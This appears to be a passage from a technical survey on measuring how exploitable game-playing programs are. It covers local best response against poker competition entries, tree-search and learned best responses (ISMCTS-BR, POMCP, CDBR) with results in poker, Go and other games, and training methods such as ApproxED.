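Lisý and Bowling tested four programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition, including the second- and third-placed entries of 2016, Slumbot and Act1. They also tested a program that distinguishes every hand but considers only four actions: fold, call, bet the pot and go all-in. LBR played 50,000 deals from each seat in most tests. The figures are in milliblinds per hand, with 95% margins between 37 and 152:

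| LBR's options | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot | Act1 | Full-card program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 | −424 |
| 56 bet sizes | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 | 1,607 |
| Pot or all-in, last two rounds only | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
| 56 bet sizes, last two rounds only | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |

In the last two rows, LBR checked or called until the third of the four betting rounds. Its best result against Act1 was 3,302 ± 122 milliblinds per hand, so Lisý and Bowling could say with 97.5% confidence that every competition program was exploitable for more than 3,180. A program that folds every hand loses only 750. The matches among the top three programs of 2016 were all decided by less than 24. Slumbot beat Act1 in the competition, although LBR won more from Slumbot than from Act1.

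Most of the two Hyperborean programs' losses to LBR came from their grouping of similar hands. LBR won 4,743 from the 2013 version and 4,789 from the 2014 version using only the bet sizes that the programs were designed to handle. Allowing other bet sizes increased its winnings slightly against the 2013 version but not against the 2014 version.

#### Why more options can make LBR worse

Extra actions never reduce the value of a true best response, because it can ignore them, but they can reduce LBR's winnings. Against Hyperborean 2013, LBR won 1,048 with no bets but only 619 when it could use 56 bet sizes throughout the hand. It bets too much before it has much information about the opponent's cards, or makes the opponent fold before the pot has grown.

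LBR's error is easy to calculate against a program that always calls. When each player has 200 big blinds, the best response waits for all the cards and goes all-in with the better half of its hands. It wins three quarters of these bets, for an average of 200 · 1/2 · (3/4 − 1/4) = 50 big blinds per hand. LBR goes all-in as soon as it is a slight favourite, and won 34 big blinds per hand. When Lisý and Bowling made it wait until the third round, it won 49.

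A low LBR figure can be very misleading, as the results against the full-card program show. When restricted to the program's own four actions, LBR lost 536 milliblinds per hand, although an exact best response with the same restriction wins 90. With 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, LBR won 2,403. The program has to treat a bet of any other size as one of its own sizes, and LBR can exploit the difference. With only seven options, including a minimum bet and bets of two, four and eight times the pot, LBR still won 1,849.

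For every bet it considers, LBR needs the program's strategy with each of up to 1,326 possible private hands. With n bet sizes, playing a hand can therefore take about 1,326n times as much computation as ordinary play, or only about n + 1 times as much if the program computes its strategy for all private hands at once. Playing a batch of 1,000 hands took half an hour when LBR could only fold or call, and up to eight hours with 56 bets.

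### Learning a response with tree search

LBR's check-or-call rule makes sense only in poker. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) replaces it with a neural network that learns the value of the rest of the game. The method, ISMCTS-BR, combines this network with information set Monte Carlo tree search. Once the opponent's strategy is fixed, the responder faces a single-player problem, which reinforcement learning can handle.

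At an information set I, ISMCTS-BR chooses an action as follows:

1. It samples a history h from I, which fixes the hidden information, such as the opponent's cards. The probability of h is π₋ᵢ(h) divided by the sum of π₋ᵢ over all histories in I. The responder's own factor cancels because of perfect recall.
2. It plays forward from h. The opponent's moves come from the fixed strategy. At the responder's decisions, the search favours actions that have done well so far, that the network recommends, or that it has rarely tried.
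3. When it reaches a new position, it adds the position to the tree and takes the network's estimate of its value. If the game ends first, it uses the actual payoff.
4. It updates the averages along the path and starts again with a new sample. After a set number of simulations, it chooses an action according to how often the search tried each one.

The search stores its statistics by information set, so the responder cannot choose different actions against cards it cannot see.

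The games it plays then provide training data. For an information set where the network predicted the value v and the action probabilities p(a), the method minimises

(z − v)² − Σ m(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖².

Here z is the final result of the game and m(a) is the share of simulations that tried action a. The first term improves the value estimate, the second trains the network to give higher probability to actions the search tried more often, and the last keeps the network's weights θ small. Better action probabilities make the next search more efficient. The network's input contains only the information available to the responder, so its value estimate is an average over the hidden possibilities.

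Computing the probabilities in step 1 requires the opponent's strategy and a list of every possible hidden state. In hold'em, the list has 1,225 hands before any public cards appear. In Stratego, where each player hides the identities of 40 pieces, the list would be far too long. If the opponent's program reveals only its actions, the researchers can query it repeatedly or train a network to imitate it. An inaccurate imitation weakens the response, but the bound still holds if the final test is against the real program.

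### Searching with the wrong beliefs

Standard information set tree search does not weight hidden states by the opponent's reach probability, so it may treat every possible hand as equally likely, whatever the opponent has done. In Kuhn poker, this mistake makes player 1 call every bet with a Queen, even against an opponent who never bluffs. More simulations do not help, because they only make the wrong estimate more precise.

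Tree search can converge to a best response if its beliefs are correct. *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* (Silver and Veness, 2010) presents POMCP, a planner for a single decision-maker who cannot see the full state of the world. POMCP builds a tree of the decision-maker's possible actions and observations, and starts each simulation from a state drawn from its current beliefs. If those beliefs are exact and the search explores enough, its value estimates converge to the optimal values in any problem of limited length, with a bias of order log N / N after N visits to a node. A game against a fixed opponent is a problem of this kind, with the opponent's cards as part of the hidden state.

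POMCP estimates its beliefs from a collection of sample states, called particles, and a simulator, rather than calculating them with a formula. After a real action and observation, it draws particles, runs each through the simulator and keeps the new state only if the simulated observation matches the real one. In the earlier Kuhn example, where player 2 bluffs with half of all Jacks, suppose player 1 checks a Queen, player 2 bets, and POMCP draws 50 particles with a Jack and 50 with a King. In the simulations, player 2 bets with all 50 Kings and, on average, 25 of the Jacks. Keeping those particles gives the Jack a probability of 1/3, which is the exact value.

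This approach needs only a simulator that can play the opponent's moves, not a list of hidden states or access to the opponent's probabilities. Silver and Veness used it on a Battleship problem with about 10¹⁸ states and a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁵⁶. But if the opponent makes a move with probability 1/1,000, only about one particle in 1,000 survives. Over a long game the planner can run out of useful particles, so Silver and Veness add new ones by slightly changing those that remain. ISMCTS-BR avoids this problem by computing the probabilities exactly.

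#### Why an equilibrium needs more than correct beliefs

Timbers and colleagues cite *Online Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization for Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Lisý, Lanctot and Bowling, 2015) for the claim that ordinary tree search fails to converge. That paper's main example concerns the harder problem of finding an equilibrium, where even correct beliefs are not enough.

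Chance tosses a coin, and player 1 chooses left or right without seeing it. On heads, the game ends and player 1 wins 1 for left or 0 for right. On tails, player 2 also chooses left or right without seeing player 1's choice, and player 1 wins 3 if their choices match. In equilibrium, player 1 chooses each side half the time, while player 2 chooses left one third of the time.

Now suppose player 2 starts a search after tails. Player 1 is equally likely to have gone left or right, so both of player 2's actions lose 1.5 on average and the search could recommend any mix of them. If it recommends each half the time, player 1 can always go left and earn 1.25 instead of the equilibrium value of 1. The correct probabilities depend on the payoff after heads, which play can no longer reach. Lisý and colleagues solve this by starting every simulation from the beginning of the game, even in the middle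 of a match, while steering more of them towards the current situation. They found that ordinary information set search could become more exploitable with more computing time.

A best responder doesn't have this difficulty. If player 1's strategy is fixed at choosing each side half the time, both of player 2's actions are best responses, and so is any mixture of them.

### Tests with known answers

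Timbers and colleagues first tried ISMCTS-BR on opponents whose exact exploitability is known. In limit hold'em, they compared it with LBR against three very simple programs. The table gives the sum over the two seats, in milliblinds per hand:

| Opponent | ISMCTS-BR | LBR | Exact best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Always calls | 2,270 | 2,310 | 2,330 |
| Plays at random | 7,960 | 5,690 | 8,800 |

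Against the random player, ISMCTS-BR achieved 90% of the possible winnings and LBR 65%. LBR did slightly better against the program that always calls, because that opponent behaves exactly as LBR's rule assumes. In no-limit hold'em, the two methods were again close against the program that always calls, with ISMCTS-BR winning 49.7 big blinds per hand and LBR at best 49.0. ISMCTS-BR won 47.9 against a program that calls or raises with equal probability, almost twice LBR's 24.4.

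ISMCTS-BR found at least 95% of the possible winnings against random players in Leduc poker, small versions of Goofspiel, and Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives chase a hidden fugitive. Random opponents are easy to beat, so a harder test used strategies from ten iterations of CFR+ in Goofspiel and Scotland Yard. Against these, it found between 94.9% and 99.9% of the exact value. All these games are small enough for an exact calculation, so the results do not guarantee the same accuracy in larger ones.

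Training time also gives some idea of how hard a weakness is to find. In Leduc poker, a program that always folds and a strategy from seven iterations of CFR+ have almost the same exploitability, 1 and 1.01, but ISMCTS-BR took longer to learn to beat the CFR+ strategy. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the work with different experiments, makes the same point about chess, where a program that loses to one clever line of play is as exploitable as one that always resigns, but plays much better.

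### AlphaZero in Go

Go has no hidden information, so step 1 of the search is trivial, but the game is far too large to compute an exact best response. Timbers and colleagues trained two versions of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learns by playing itself. One learned to predict the final result of the game, and the other learned to predict its own estimate 25 steps later. The first version won only 23.25% of games against the second, but ISMCTS-BR won about 20% of its games against the first and about 40% against the second. A developer who compared the two versions only by direct matches would have chosen the one that ISMCTS-BR beat more often.

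These percentages depended heavily on the training method. AlphaZero normally runs 800 simulations before each move. In another experiment, ISMCTS-BR first trained against a version with one simulation, then moved on to 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800. After this training, it won around 90% of games. The earlier figures were valid lower bounds but much too low, so they are weak evidence about which version is safer.

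In its own search, ISMCTS-BR predicted AlphaZero's moves using AlphaZero's network without the 800 simulations. This saved time but made the predictions less accurate. The win rates are still valid because AlphaZero used its full search in the games used to calculate them.

Each experiment used about 128 of Google's TPUv4 machine-learning chips to play games and four older TPUv2 chips to train the network. Training took 100,000 steps of 2,048 examples each, about 205 million in total. Every new opponent requires another training run.

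### Responses without a new training run

Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021), in *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*, avoid this problem with a method called CDBR. It searches a few moves ahead against the fixed opponent, then uses a value function based on equilibrium play from there on. The value function depends only on the game, so the same network works against every opponent, including one the player has just met.

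All three methods have played against Slumbot, using the same actions: fold, call, bet the pot or go all-in.

| Method | Winnings in milliblinds per hand |
|---|---|
| ISMCTS-BR | 1,259 (no margin of error reported) |
| LBR | 1,388 ± 150 |
| CDBR | 1,774 ± 137 |

LBR won much less than the 2016 figure of 4,020 because these results are for a later reconstruction of Slumbot. LBR also no longer benefited from waiting until the third round. The learned response took a lot of computation and gave the lowest of the three bounds, although it had done better against simple programs.

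If its value function is exact, CDBR never earns less than the value of the game. LBR has no such guarantee. In Leduc poker, after 34 iterations of counterfactual regret minimisation, LBR could no longer find any gain against the resulting strategy. Searching deeper does not always improve CDBR, because the search may exploit a small early mistake and so steer away from a part of the game where the opponent would have made a larger one.

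CDBR also misses any weakness beyond its search depth, because it assumes perfect play there. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) replaces the single value with a small table. When the search reaches its limit, each player chooses from a short list of strategies for the rest of the game, and the table gives the expected payoff for each pair. Putting the model of the opponent on the list in place of the usual strategies lets the search account for later mistakes. In poker and Battleship, this more than doubled the winnings from opponents who made such mistakes. The method also uses the hidden coin of the restricted Nash response, which limits the losses if the model is wrong.

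### Learned opponents in recent evaluations

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 use ordinary reinforcement learning to train a best response, without tree search or exact beliefs. The test then needs less computation and is easier to apply to new games, but there is usually no exact answer to check the result against.

*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tests Solly, a program for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, by training deep Q-networks against saved versions of it. The network won about 1.0 per round against a version of Solly with only 10,000 steps of training. In the three-player game, one network plays against two copies of Solly. This estimates what a single player can gain by deviating, but not what two players could gain by working together.

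*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains an opponent with PPO until its results stop improving. The opponent won about 99% of its games against a policy trained with PPO in a single-player setting. Policies trained with two-player methods, including policy-space response oracles, were mostly harder to exploit, but the opponent still won more than half its games against each of them, which shows that none was an equilibrium strategy.

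A failed search is harder to interpret than a successful one. *NashDreamer* checks that a response earns at least as much as the strategy already in the same seat, since the response could copy that strategy. If it earns less, the paper marks the search as failed instead of reporting that the opponent is safe. None of the searches in its main results failed this check, though a response can pass and still be far from the best one. The paper trains ten responses with PPO, for 3,000 steps each, and keeps the highest result. This is a tenth of the training used for the largest model it evaluates, on the reasoning that beating a fixed opponent is easier than finding an equilibrium.

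*Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), which deals with systems of up to thousands of agents, varies the learning method as well. It fixes the strategy of all agents but one and trains three responses for the remaining agent: one with PPO, one with the simpler policy-gradient method REINFORCE, and one that looks a single step ahead. The estimate comes from whichever response performs best over 1,000 test episodes. Different methods are less likely to fail in the same way than repeated runs of one method.

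### Training against a learned best response

A learned response can also help to improve a strategy. Martin and Sandholm (2025), in *ApproxED*, study games with continuous choices, such as prices or positions, and train the strategies and the responses together. For a strategy profile x and a profile of responses y, they define

φ(x, y) = Σᵢ [uᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(x)],

which is the total that the players would gain if each alone switched to the response in y. Its maximum over y is the sum version of exploitability. The obvious method is to adjust y to increase φ while adjusting x to reduce it, but this can cycle forever. Suppose one player picks x to make the product xy small and the other picks y to make it large, both between −1 and 1. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. Whenever x changes sign, the best y jumps from one end of the range to the other, and the second player has to learn it again.

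Martin and Sandholm therefore train a network b that takes the whole strategy profile as input and outputs a response for each player. In the example, the network can learn to answer a positive x with 1 and a negative x with −1. The first player then faces the payoff |x| and can simply move towards 0. With w for the network's weights, the strategy and the network change together in the directions

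x: −∇ₓ φ(x, b(w, x)) and w: +∇_w φ(x, b(w, x)).

Their second method keeps ten candidate responses per player and trains x against whichever is currently best. In the example, two candidates, 1 and −1, would be enough. When only the best candidate learned, one sometimes dominated from the start and the others never improved. Martin and Sandholm fixed this by letting all the candidates learn, with more weight on those that currently do better.

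Both methods outperformed earlier ones across a range of continuous games. But the quantity they minimise is still a lower bound. If the responses are too weak to exploit a flaw in x, training does not penalise it, so the finished strategy needs to be tested against new responses trained separately.
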